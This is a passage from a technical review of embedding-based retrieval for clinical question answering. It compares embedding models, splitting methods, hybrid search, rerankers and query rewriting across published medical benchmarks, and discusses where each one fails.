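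Mikkelsen found an average cosine similarity of 0.958 for BioBERT, 0.930 for ClinicalBERT and 0.974 for Phi-3-mini, a small general language model. The average was 0.300 for BioLORD-2023, which is explicitly trained to spread embeddings out.

Whitening can partly repair the embeddings without retraining the model. It subtracts the average document embedding, which in the example would remove the shared 7, and rescales the rest so that no direction dominates. When Mikkelsen tried it, mean reciprocal rank rose by between 0.07 and 0.30 for the seven weaker configurations and fell by between 0.02 and 0.05 for the six built on smaller retrieval-trained models. The effect depended heavily on a technical setting, which determined whether whitening helped or hurt several of the models. Most hospitals would find it simpler to start with a model that doesn't need the repair.

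A developer can check for anisotropy in a few minutes by embedding some random documents and averaging the cosine similarities between them. But a low average doesn't guarantee good retrieval. E5-Mistral, a retrieval model built on a large language model, had a low average of 0.546 but scored only 0.32.

### A benchmark on three clinical collections

*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026), the larger companion study, is the most detailed comparison of embedding models for clinical text. It used three collections of 500 documents each: dictated medical transcriptions from 40 specialties, published case reports, and synthetic notes written by a language model. It tested ten embedding models, two of them also in a modified form, for a total of 12 configurations.

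Mikkelsen tested 12 configurations on three collections, with two kinds of query and four ways of splitting the documents, for 288 conditions. She tested BM25, the keyword formula, only on whole documents, which brought the total to 294. Every query had exactly one right document. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the first ten results, for keyword queries on whole documents.

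| Model | Type | Transcriptions | Case reports | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | General, for retrieval | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE-base | General, for retrieval | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| GTE-base | General, for retrieval | 0.730 | 0.413 | 0.219 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General, commercial | 0.711 | 0.410 | 0.273 |
| BM25 | Keyword search | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
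| MedCPT | Biomedical, for retrieval | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD-2023 | Biomedical, contrastive | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| Phi-3-mini | General language model | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| BioBERT | Biomedical, word guessing | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT | Clinical, word guessing | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| E5-Mistral | Large model, for retrieval | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.042 |

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT performed poorly on every collection despite their medical training. The ranking of the best models changed with the collection. A hospital that tested only on transcriptions would choose Nomic-embed-text, but on case reports that model performed much worse than BM25 and also worse than MedCPT, a model trained on searches of the biomedical literature. With keyword queries, the rankings on transcriptions and case reports had a Kendall correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the same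 order and 0 means no relation. With full-sentence queries, the correlations between collections were 0.82 to 0.87.

Mikkelsen then calculated how much of the variation in scores across the 288 conditions each factor accounted for. The model accounted for 40.8%, the collection for 24.6% and the query format for 19.2%. The interaction between collection and format added 5.2%, bringing the total for context (collection and format together) to 49.0%. The model's 40.8% excludes interactions. With them included, its share is 47.6%, about the same as context's.

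These percentages depend on which models were tested. The spread between models is large mainly because several are unsuitable for search. Among the four general models at the top of the table, scores on transcriptions differ by less than 0.06. A buyer who has ruled out the unsuitable models would probably gain more from improving the queries and documents than from choosing among those four. The percentages also describe averages over hundreds of queries. When Mikkelsen analyzed queries individually, model, collection and format together explained only 37.3% of the variation, because some queries are harder than others.

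BioLORD-2023's score on case reports rose from 0.225 to 0.884 when full-sentence queries replaced keyword queries, and the average gain on that collection was about 0.40. Much of this gain probably comes from how Mikkelsen made the queries. The full-sentence queries were usually the opening sentences of the document being searched for, which a physician would not type in practice. The keyword queries were terms that a simple program had picked out, and some were irrelevant.

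To check whether this design distorted the rankings, Mikkelsen repeated the test on 100 documents per collection. GPT-4o, a language model, first extracted details such as the diagnosis and specialty, then wrote queries from those details without seeing the text. The models' ranking stayed broadly similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.90, but the overall average score rose from 0.458 to 0.701, and BM25's score for keyword queries on the synthetic notes rose from 0.266 to 0.856. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for which models to avoid than for how often any of them will find the right document.

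It has other limits. A collection of 500 documents is far smaller than a hospital's index, and none of the three collections consists of real hospital records. Most of the models are older, and Mikkelsen notes that newer ones such as GTE-Qwen2 and NV-Embed are missing. The result for E5-Mistral is also hard to interpret. Language models produce a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and the developer has to turn these lists into one embedding, a step called pooling. Mikkelsen followed the vendor's advice to use only the last list. Averaging all the lists instead raised the score on transcriptions from 0.062 to 0.344. Mikkelsen suggests that clinical text differs too much from the model's training data, but the model does well on general benchmarks, so the low score could also come from a mistake in the setup.

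### Medical models and general models

Large models do better in tests on real hospital notes. *CliniQ* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 discharge summaries from a US hospital database, split into 16,550 passages. The queries were 1,246 names of diseases, procedures and drugs, and GPT-4o judged most of the matches. Its judgments were almost always right on a sample that two senior M.D. candidates also annotated. In searches within a single patient's summary, NV-Embed-v2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, had the best mean reciprocal rank of any single method at 0.87, compared with 0.72 for BM25.

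Zhao and colleagues conclude that general models outperform medical ones, which holds for the largest models they tested. But MedCPT, a small biomedical model, scored 0.84 and beat general models several times its size. It was trained on real PubMed searches and the articles users chose, so its training data included both medical text and matched pairs of searches and articles. When the search covered all patients, however, MedCPT's score fell to 0.47, below BM25's 0.59.

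Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*. For each of ten exam questions, each embedding model had to pick the right explanation from a pool of all ten. GTE-Qwen2, a general retrieval model, got 9 of 10 right, and a version of BioBERT got 4. Judging by its name, this BioBERT had been further trained on pairs of sentences, so even the improved version did poorly.

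The ten questions are weak evidence because there are so few of them and the researchers chose them because most of their systems got them wrong. The two models differed on five questions, all in favor of GTE-Qwen2. If they were equally good, five differences would all favor the same model about once in 16 tries. A larger comparison in the same study, without GTE-Qwen2, shows that small samples can mislead. On 46 questions, the best system used the medical model MedEmbed and answered 71.7% correctly, against 65.2% with the general model Stella under the same settings. On 350 questions, Stella came out ahead. Under one combination of settings, with four passages per question, the choice of embedding model made no statistically detectable difference to the answers. Under all the other settings, the overall test found differences among the systems.

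A hospital can also train a model on its own documents. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues did this at University Hospital Essen in Germany and reported it in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (2026). They took 400,000 documents, with equal numbers of discharge letters, radiology reports, pathology reports and operation reports, and split them into about 3.2 million passages. A language model wrote five questions for each passage, and an automatic format check left 11 million question-answer pairs. The researchers used 80% of these to continue the contrastive training of multilingual-e5-large, an existing general model, pairing each question with the passage it came from. Each batch had 1,024 pairs, and a training run took about eight days on one graphics processor.

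A physician examined 200 of the training pairs and found 24% faulty. In 36 pairs the passage didn't answer the question, and another 12 had factual or medical errors. Even so, mean average precision in a search through 173,933 passages nearly doubled after training, from 0.14 to 0.27. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing all the right passages near the top.

The answers improved much less. Arzideh and colleagues tested them in a search across many patients and in one limited to the right patient's documents. The first three measures in the table compare the generated answer with a reference answer. For contextual precision, another language model rates whether relevant passages came first.

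| Measure | Many patients, before | Many patients, after | One patient, before | One patient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| BLEURT | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| Contextual precision | 0.685 | 0.779 | 0.868 | 0.918 |

Limiting the search to one patient leaves few passages to choose from, and the original model already handled such searches well. Bedside questions nearly always call for this kind of search, so the large retrieval gain is weak evidence of a benefit at the bedside. The measures of answer quality are also crude, because they reward similar wording and may miss a wrong dose.

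Even the retrieval gain is probably somewhat inflated. The same language model wrote the training and test questions, so the tuned model had been trained on questions in the same style as the test. Arzideh and colleagues also warn that it may have adapted to the hospital's templates. The researchers have published a version trained on pseudonymized records, in which names and other identifying details are replaced, so other hospitals can try it. That version scored 0.25 in the retrieval test, so protecting patients' identities reduced retrieval quality very little.

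### What a single embedding loses

An embedding usually preserves a passage's topic well, but a single word or digit that changes the clinical meaning may hardly affect it.

Negation is the clearest example of how embedding models can miss differences in meaning. A model may place "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" very close together because they share nearly all their words, even though they mean opposite things.

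High similarity between a statement and its negation can be useful in retrieval. If a physician asks whether a patient has diabetes, "No history of diabetes" is the passage she needs. The similarity becomes a problem when the question itself contains the negation, as in a search for patients without diabetes, or when one recommendation supports a treatment and a neighboring one advises against it.

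Most systematic tests of negation in medicine use models that match text with images. *NAST* (2026) evaluated seven of them, and all did worse on negated descriptions than on equivalent positive ones. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a model's image search with queries that name a finding and queries that rule one out, and compared the errors to those of automated tools that mistake a negated finding for a positive one. After further training on examples paired with their opposites, the model's accuracy on negated queries rose by nearly 15%, with a small loss on positive ones. The test set had only 70 images, but the result fits how contrastive training works, since the opposites were now included as wrong answers.

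Evidence on doses and thresholds is more indirect. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on invented financial sentences with details such as 2% or 20% growth. The models generally struggled to capture these details. Comparable tests on drug doses seem to be lacking. There is no obvious reason why "wait at least 6 hours" and "wait at least 24 hours" should be easier to tell apart than two growth rates, but a hospital would have to check this with its own documents.

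Zhao and colleagues tested how well retrieval handles abbreviations in medical text. They grouped the correct matches by how the passage expressed the query term. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for searches within one patient's discharge summary.

| How the passage expresses the term | BM25 | BGE-base | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Synonym | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
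| Abbreviation | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Narrower term | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Implied, such as a drug that indicates the disease | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The strongest embedding model handled synonyms almost as well as identical words, but it handled abbreviations less well. Keyword search did much worse than the model. In neurology, for example, the abbreviation "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and only the surrounding text shows which one the writer meant.

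Embedding models are largely untested on near-identical procedures. For example, carotid endarterectomy (opening the neck artery to remove plaque) and carotid stenting (widening the same artery from inside) have overlapping indications, preparation and risks, so passages about them share most of their vocabulary. The closest evidence in *CliniQ* concerns queries for drug names, for which BM25 ranked passages better than any of the embedding models when the search covered all patients. A drug name may be a single word in a long medication list, and the embedding has to summarize the whole list.

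### The limit set by vector length

Even perfect training would not remove some failures, because they come from the mathematics of embeddings. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that an embedding's dimension (the number of entries it has) limits which sets of passages a search can return.

Suppose a collection has n passages, and for every possible set of k passages there should be some query that returns exactly that set. Each passage in the set has to beat every passage outside it by at least 2γ, a safety margin that protects the ranking from small errors. Embeddings with d numbers, all scaled to length 1, can do this only if

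d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n.

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because otherwise they couldn't both keep the required margin. If we choose one query for each set, the balls of radius γ around these queries therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Since there is one ball for each set, this gives the formula.

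The bound is easy for a hospital to meet. With 10,000 passages, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, it requires only 33 dimensions, and common models have 768 to 4,096. It becomes restrictive when a search must return very large sets, since k = 1,000 would require at least 1,354. The true requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues optimized embeddings directly for the test, with no language involved, and extrapolated from the small cases they could compute. They estimated that 768 dimensions can cover every possible pair of documents in a collection of up to about 1.7 million, which is much larger than a guideline collection.

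Real models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short invented profiles, each listing things a person likes. The queries are as simple as "Who likes apples?", and each has two matching profiles. The best embedding models had trouble getting even 20% of the matching profiles into the first 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version with only 46 profiles, 12 dimensions are enough in principle, yet no embedding model solved it, so dimension alone can't explain the failure. Training a model on similar examples hardly helped.

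A LIMIT profile resembles a medication list because both contain unrelated items, any of which someone might ask about. A guideline passage usually covers one subject, so the test is less informative about guideline search. The test also favored BM25 because its queries and profiles used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 original profiles and the queries together, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. This suggests that a good reranker can correct the embeddings' ranking errors if the right passages are among its candidates.

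The theorem doesn't predict which combinations will fail, and it doesn't cover systems that can tolerate a few mistakes. It hardly matters for a question about one recommendation, but it matters more for requests that combine unrelated conditions across a large database, such as "all patients with atrial fibrillation who take apixaban and have had a brain hemorrhage". Searching coded diagnoses and prescriptions works better for those requests.

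### Newer models and a local test

Clinical tests lag behind the release of new embedding models. *MedHEB*, which appeared in November 2026, builds its baseline on the recent Qwen3-VL-Embedding, but only 7 of its 107 tasks match text with text, and the rest involve medical images. Another study from that month, *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), compared Qwen3-Embedding-8B with an older model, jina-embeddings-v2, on patients' notes. A simple statistical model predicted the patients' outcomes better from the Qwen3 embeddings, with a gain of 0.041 in AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The newer embeddings evidently contain more clinical information, but predicting an outcome is a different task from finding the passage that answers a question.

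A hospital therefore has to run its own comparison. Mikkelsen recommends BGE, GTE or Nomic as a reasonable starting point and BM25 as a baseline in every test. Given the results on hospital notes, one of the newer large models is also worth testing if the hospital has the hardware. The test queries should come from clinicians who haven't just read the documents, and should include abbreviations and the short, careless phrases that people type on a busy ward.

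A second set of test queries can target the details that embeddings lose. The tester collects pairs of passages that differ in one clinically important detail, such as a dose, a waiting time, the word "not" or the name of a procedure. For each pair, she writes a query that only one passage answers. The score is the share of queries for which the model ranks that passage above the other. A model that ignores the detail will be right about half the time. If the score is close to half, the system needs keyword search or a reranker for such questions, even if the model does well on ordinary queries.

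Setup errors can make a good model look weak. Some models expect a short label before each query and passage, and the pooling method can matter a lot, as E5-Mistral's score shows. The developer should reproduce one of the vendor's published examples before testing on clinical text. A commercial model that runs on the vendor's servers may be ruled out for patient records because the hospital has to send out every passage and query. Arzideh and colleagues report that their tuned model can run on ordinary hospital servers without a graphics processor.

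It's better to do all this before indexing the full collection. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, even when they have the same length, so changing the model later means converting every passage again and repeating the tests.

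## Splitting documents, wording queries and combining search methods

After choosing an embedding model, a hospital still has to decide how to split its documents, how to turn a physician's question into a search query, and whether to combine several search methods.

Long documents have to be split because many embedding models read only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of a text. In *When Cases Get Rare*, the BGE-large model found 66.0% of the right documents within its first ten results when the researchers cut each document off at 512 tokens. It found 87.5% when they split the documents and the long questions into passages instead.

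### Where to cut

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it after a fixed number of characters or tokens, usually repeating the end of one passage at the start of the next. According to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), long passages bring in irrelevant text, while short ones are easier to find but may lack the context needed for an answer. One compromise, called small2big, searches short passages and gives the generator the longer passage around each match.

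The main alternative is to split the document at its own headings. Both methods can go wrong with the 2026 stroke guideline. Suppose a scan shows that the woman with the weak leg has a clot that specialists could remove through a catheter (thrombectomy), and her physician asks whether to give thrombolysis first. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend giving it as rapidly as possible to patients "eligible for both" treatments. But this patient takes apixaban, a DOAC, and the guideline covers recent DOAC use in a separate table of special situations.

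| Splitting method | What the generator is likely to receive |
|---|---|
| Fixed length | The recommendation, perhaps cut short, with the end of the previous section attached |
| At headings | Both recommendations on combining the treatments, with their strength ratings, but no exceptions |
| At headings, with the table copied out row by row | The same recommendations, and a passage reading "Thrombolysis, special situations: DOAC within 48 hours, relative contraindication" |

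Even the third method works only if the retriever finds the second passage. A developer can make that more likely by linking the exceptions to every recommendation that contains the word "eligible", so that the system always fetches them together.

Page layout can also cause errors. The table belongs to the section on thrombolysis but appears several paragraphs later, in the middle of the section on thrombectomy. A program that files text under the most recent heading would mislabel every row. Strength ratings can also be attached to the wrong recommendation. In the extracted text, the rating "3: Harm" for streptokinase comes directly after the recommendation on urokinase, which the guideline rates only as having no benefit. Splitting the text just after that rating would attach the harm warning to urokinase.

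A lost exception can also make the advice too strict. The article *Intravenous thrombolysis in acute ischemic stroke after recent direct oral anticoagulant intake* reports that guidelines discourage thrombolysis within 48 hours of taking a DOAC. Two sentences later, it adds that the American guideline permits physicians to consider thrombolysis if clotting tests and kidney function are normal. If the document is split between those sentences, the passage with the advice against thrombolysis no longer includes the exception.

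In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of splitting a reference text on nose surgery. They used 30 common questions about recovery and kept the rest of the system the same. Their "adaptive" method adds sentences to a passage while the topic stays the same, up to about 500 words, then adds a short machine-written heading. In the table, precision is the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the system retrieved.

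| Splitting method | Precision | Recall | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.17 | 0.40 | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Sentences grouped by topic | 0.33 | 0.75 | 9 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Single statements | 0.39 | 0.71 | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Adaptive | 0.50 | 0.88 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Surgeons tend to write an instruction, its timing and its exception side by side. For example, patients should start rinsing with saline after the splint comes out, but not while the nose is bleeding. Fixed-length splitting often separated these parts. The adaptive method kept them together, but the researchers didn't test this separately from its headings, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy. Only the difference in accuracy between adaptive and fixed-length splitting was statistically significant. Grouping by topic barely tested search,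 because that method aimed for just six passages and the system retrieved five.

Nguyen and colleagues saw similar damage in an anesthesiology textbook, where fixed-length splitting produced cut-off phrases and fragments of page headers. Retrieval succeeded for 8 of 10 questions with fixed-length splitting and for all 10 with splitting by meaning. The evidence from outside medicine is mixed. *Knowledge Compression via Question Generation* (2025) cites one comparison in which fixed passages of 200 words matched or beat splitting by meaning, and another in which splitting by structure consistently beat fixed lengths on financial documents. In Mikkelsen's benchmark, the splitting method made little difference, but the test only required the model to find the right document, so it couldn't detect a missing exception.

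Adding the chain of headings to each passage has a large effect on search results. *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) reports that removing the headings changed the top result for 86.9% of 1,600 queries on a non-medical collection. That figure doesn't measure how often the headings improved the result.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested two ways of splitting documents on four European heart guidelines whose tables they had transcribed and checked by hand. Their system retrieved passages to check statements in answers that a model had already written. Over three runs, it caught 42 of 59 confirmed errors whether each passage was a whole recommendation table or a single recommendation. Limiting the search to the right guideline raised the number to 43, and limiting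 it to the right section raised it to 47. The researchers knew which section each question came from, but a bedside system would have to work that out, and a wrong guess would exclude the answer.

Tables usually need separate treatment. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* describes a hepatitis C system whose developers converted the guideline's drug-interaction tables into text lists by hand. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided text extraction by retrieving images of whole pages and giving them to a model that can read images. In a single run, this raised average accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions by only 1.0 percentage point over text passages. For a small set of guidelines, transcribing the important tables by hand is probably safer, because a clinician only has to check the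 result once.

### The German neurovascular study

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, traced wrong answers to their causes. They used two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck and one on acute ischemic stroke. A program split these into 490 and 280 passages respectively, without breaking sentences. They report a maximum passage length of 1,024 characters, but they also estimate that five passages came to about 4,000 tokens, so the limit was probably 1,024 tokens.

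Two radiologists wrote 85 questions in German. For each question, the system retrieved five passages with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and gave them to four language models. GPT-4o-mini also answered without retrieval. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model had written them and settled disagreements by discussion. One researcher then classified the cause of every wrong answer given with retrieval.

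| Generator | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong | Wrong because of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 48 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no retrieval | 17 | 40 | 28 | |

Retrieval nearly tripled GPT-4o-mini's correct answers, from 20.0% to 57.6%. The differences between the four generators with retrieval were not statistically significant.

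Of the 50 wrong answers given with retrieval, 40 (80%) came from retrieval failures. In some cases the search confused carotid endarterectomy with stenting, two procedures for the same narrowed artery. In others the passage contained an unreadable table, or the answer was spread across several passages. Eight more errors came from faulty reasoning, such as misreading the age limits for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve swelling. The last two came from vague questions, such as one about when to use two antiplatelet drugs that didn't name a condition.

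The 80% figure is less reliable than it appears. All four generators received the same passages, so one failed search could produce four wrong answers, and the 40 retrieval errors may come from as few as 11 questions. Vach and colleagues also didn't classify the 78 inaccurate answers, and the generators may have been at fault more often in those. Still, replacing the generator would not have fixed most of the wrong answers, because even the best generator depended on the same passages.

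The researchers then compared five search methods. They had Llama 3.1 write one question for each of 384 randomly chosen passages and counted how often each method returned the source passage among its first five results.

| Search method | Source passage found |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.0% |
| bge-m3 | 78.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 74.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 70.1% |
| distiluse-base-multilingual | 34.1% |

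BM25 beat bge-m3 by 14 questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models perform poorly on medical words missing from their vocabularies. The lead may also come from how the researchers made the questions. A language model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, and BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A physician who hasn't just read the guideline might write "surgery on the neck artery" instead of "endarterectomy". Zhao and colleagues' test on discharge summaries showed that BM25 handles such synonyms poorly.

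The scoring is also flawed because it counts only the source passage as correct. An embedding model gets no credit for ranking another passage first, even if that passage answers the question equally well in different words. The test is therefore a good reason to include BM25, but it can't show that keyword search would beat embeddings on physicians' own questions.

### Combining keyword and embedding search

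Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their results. The system can't simply add the scores, because a cosine similarity never exceeds 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Most developers instead use reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists. *Self-MedRAG* (2026), a medical system that repeats its searches, uses the standard form:

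RRF(p) = Σᵢ 1 / (60 + rankᵢ(p))

Here rankᵢ(p) is the position of passage p in list i. A passage missing from a list scores zero for that list. Suppose the physician asks whether a patient with a mild stroke who takes apixaban can have thrombolysis. The ranks in this table are invented.

| Passage | Embedding rank | BM25 rank | Fused score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent DOAC use | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 | 1 |
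| Disabling deficits | 2 | 5 | 1/62 + 1/65 = 0.0315 | 2 |
| Mild, non-disabling deficits | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303 | 3 |
| Apixaban to prevent later strokes | 30 | 2 | 1/90 + 1/62 = 0.0272 | 4 |

With k = 2, embedding search alone would have left out the passage on DOACs. Fusion put it first because BM25 matched the drug's name and the embedding model also ranked it fairly high.

The constant 60 makes agreement between the lists count for more than a first place in one of them. A passage that BM25 ranks first but the embedding model does not retrieve scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage at position 61 in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and so ranks higher. Fusion can therefore push an exact match on a dose or a drug name down the results, even though developers add BM25 to find such matches.

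Weights can reduce this problem. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* multiplies each list's contribution by a weight. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) gives BM25 a weight of 0.70 and embeddings 0.30, because BM25 did better on its patient notes. A hospital should choose its own weights on one set of questions and test them on another.

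Hybrid search can greatly increase the share of relevant documents found in a long list of results. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) tested it on 3,986 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions written by experts. The first 200 results contained 99.3% of the relevant documents with hybrid search, compared with 80.6% with BM25 and about 83% with embeddings. But a generator rarely receives 200 documents, and the first ten hybrid results contained 68.7% of the relevant ones.

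Gains in the final short list may be much smaller. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five search methods on 250 BioASQ questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages each time, and it both wrote and graded the answers. In this study, precision is the share of retrieved passages that were relevant, recall is how fully the passages covered the information needed, and faithfulness is how well the passages supported the answer.

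| Method | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| Hybrid | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| Embeddings, then reranker | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 |
| Passages chosen for variety | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 |

Hybrid search made almost no difference here. Faithfulness hardly changed with any method, but an answer can score well on faithfulness while accurately reporting the wrong passages.

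### What a reranker adds and costs

Because a reranker processes the question and a passage together, it can detect that the question specifies 0.25 mg and the passage 0.4 mg. But it can only do this once the question is known. For each question, Bal and Puhan's reranker processed 30 candidate passages and kept ten. Running it on all 45,491 passages in their index would have been far too slow.

The reranker raised precision from 0.809 to 0.852, but recall fell from 0.887 to 0.852, so it apparently pushed some needed passages out of the top ten. The confidence intervals overlap for both measures. The reranker was a small general model trained on web searches, and a medical one might do better.

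Using a large language model as the reranker adds time. In Chen and colleagues' system, embedding search through about 350,000 pages took less than 30 milliseconds, while the language model took 3.8 seconds to sort the candidates. The language model also dropped relevant pages that the first search had found, which caused 19.7% of the system's errors on one set of exam questions. A developer can detect this by recording the candidates before and after reranking.

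### Rewriting the question

Physicians often type fragments, and a description of a patient may not contain the words a guideline uses. Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the question before the search. In the simplest version, the model writes several rewordings and the system merges their search results. This method had the lowest precision in Bal and Puhan's comparison, but their merging rule may partly explain this. The rule ranked passages by how many rewordings had found them and broke ties by document number, which is unrelated to relevance. Ties must have been common, since there were only three rewordings.

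A more ambitious version has the model reason about the case before the search. In a method called HyDE, the model writes hypothetical answers, and the system searches for passages that resemble them. A hypothetical answer is worded more like a textbook than the question is, so the search can find passages that the question alone would have missed.

When a model rewrites the query, the search can follow the model's first guess. Suppose a man with diabetes suddenly can't find his words because his blood sugar is low, which can imitate a stroke. The model guesses a stroke and writes a paragraph about thrombolysis, and the system retrieves five passages about stroke treatment. It misses a passage on conditions that imitate stroke, which the original question might have retrieved. The physician sees five genuine sources that all agree with the model's guess, but she doesn't see the guess itself.

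Rewriting a query can make answers less accurate. In *Ruling Out to Rule In*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several rewriting methods on three sets of medical questions with fixed answer choices. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the BioASQ yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 60.5% with the original question to 42.2% with HyDE.

### Searching away from the likely mistake

Kim and colleagues propose contrastive hypothesis retrieval, which imitates the way a physician rules out similar diseases. A language model writes two short texts. H⁺ describes the likely answer, and H⁻ describes the most plausible wrong one. The system then scores each passage d by

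S(d) = cos(d, H⁺) − λ × cos(d, H⁻)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and is normally 1. A passage with a cosine of 0.80 to H⁺ and 0.75 to H⁻ scores only 0.05. One with 0.70 and 0.40 scores 0.30 and ranks above it.

In one case, a man has a tremor, stiffness and a shuffling gait, and an antiviral drug relieves his symptoms. The drug is amantadine, which began as an antiviral and now treats Parkinson's disease. H⁺ described Parkinson's disease and its usual treatment, levodopa. Searching with H⁺ alone brought up passages about patients who had developed such symptoms as a side effect of drugs, and the generator wrongly chose the antiviral ribavirin. H⁻ described a viral brain infection that resembles Parkinson's disease. Subtracting H⁻ brought up passages on amantadine, and the generator answered correctly.

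The table gives average accuracy across the three question sets, in percent.

| Generator | Original question | HyDE | Best other rewriting method | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 47.7 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 48.1 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.8 | 68.1 |

The method also needs only one call to a language model and about 300 tokens of output, compared with about eight calls and 2,900 tokens for HyDE. It outperformed the original question with all four retrievers tested, including BM25.

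This subtraction fails when the two hypotheses are nearly the same. Papers on allergy discuss the immune proteins IL-4 and IL-13 almost interchangeably, so subtracting one also removes evidence about the other. Kim and colleagues therefore tried a smaller penalty for more similar hypotheses, for example by multiplying λ by 1 − cos(H⁺, H⁻). With Llama and their main retriever, this raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 59.1%.

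These results don't yet justify using the method at the bedside. The model received the answer choices before it wrote its hypotheses, and these indicated which mistakes to consider. A physician's question doesn't come with such a list. If the model mixed up the two hypotheses for the man with diabetes, the system would steer the search away from every passage about low blood sugar. Even with the answer choices available, a physician who reviewed 47 of the pairs judged that only nine named the main condition to rule out.

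The size of the gains is also uncertain. The largest improvements came on the yes-or-no questions, where Llama scored 41.8% with ordinary retrieval, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some answers may have been unusable for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The comparison also lacks a baseline in which the same generator answers without any retrieved passages.

A more cautious way to use rewriting is to search with the original question as well and fuse the two lists of results. The screen should show the physician the rewritten query so she can reject a wrong rewrite before reading the answer.

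### Repeated search by agents

In agentic search, a language model reads the first results, decides whether they are enough and, if not, writes a new query. This suits questions whose answer is spread across several places. For the woman on apixaban, a first search might find the rule on DOACs, and a second could look for the hospital's protocol for measuring blood levels of the drug.

Chen and colleagues tested up to three rounds of search on four sets of medical exam questions. Average accuracy was 72.8% without retrieval and 76.1% with one search. Repeated search raised it to 77.6%, and letting the model keep notes between rounds raised it to 78.6%. These figures come from one run without confidence intervals, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

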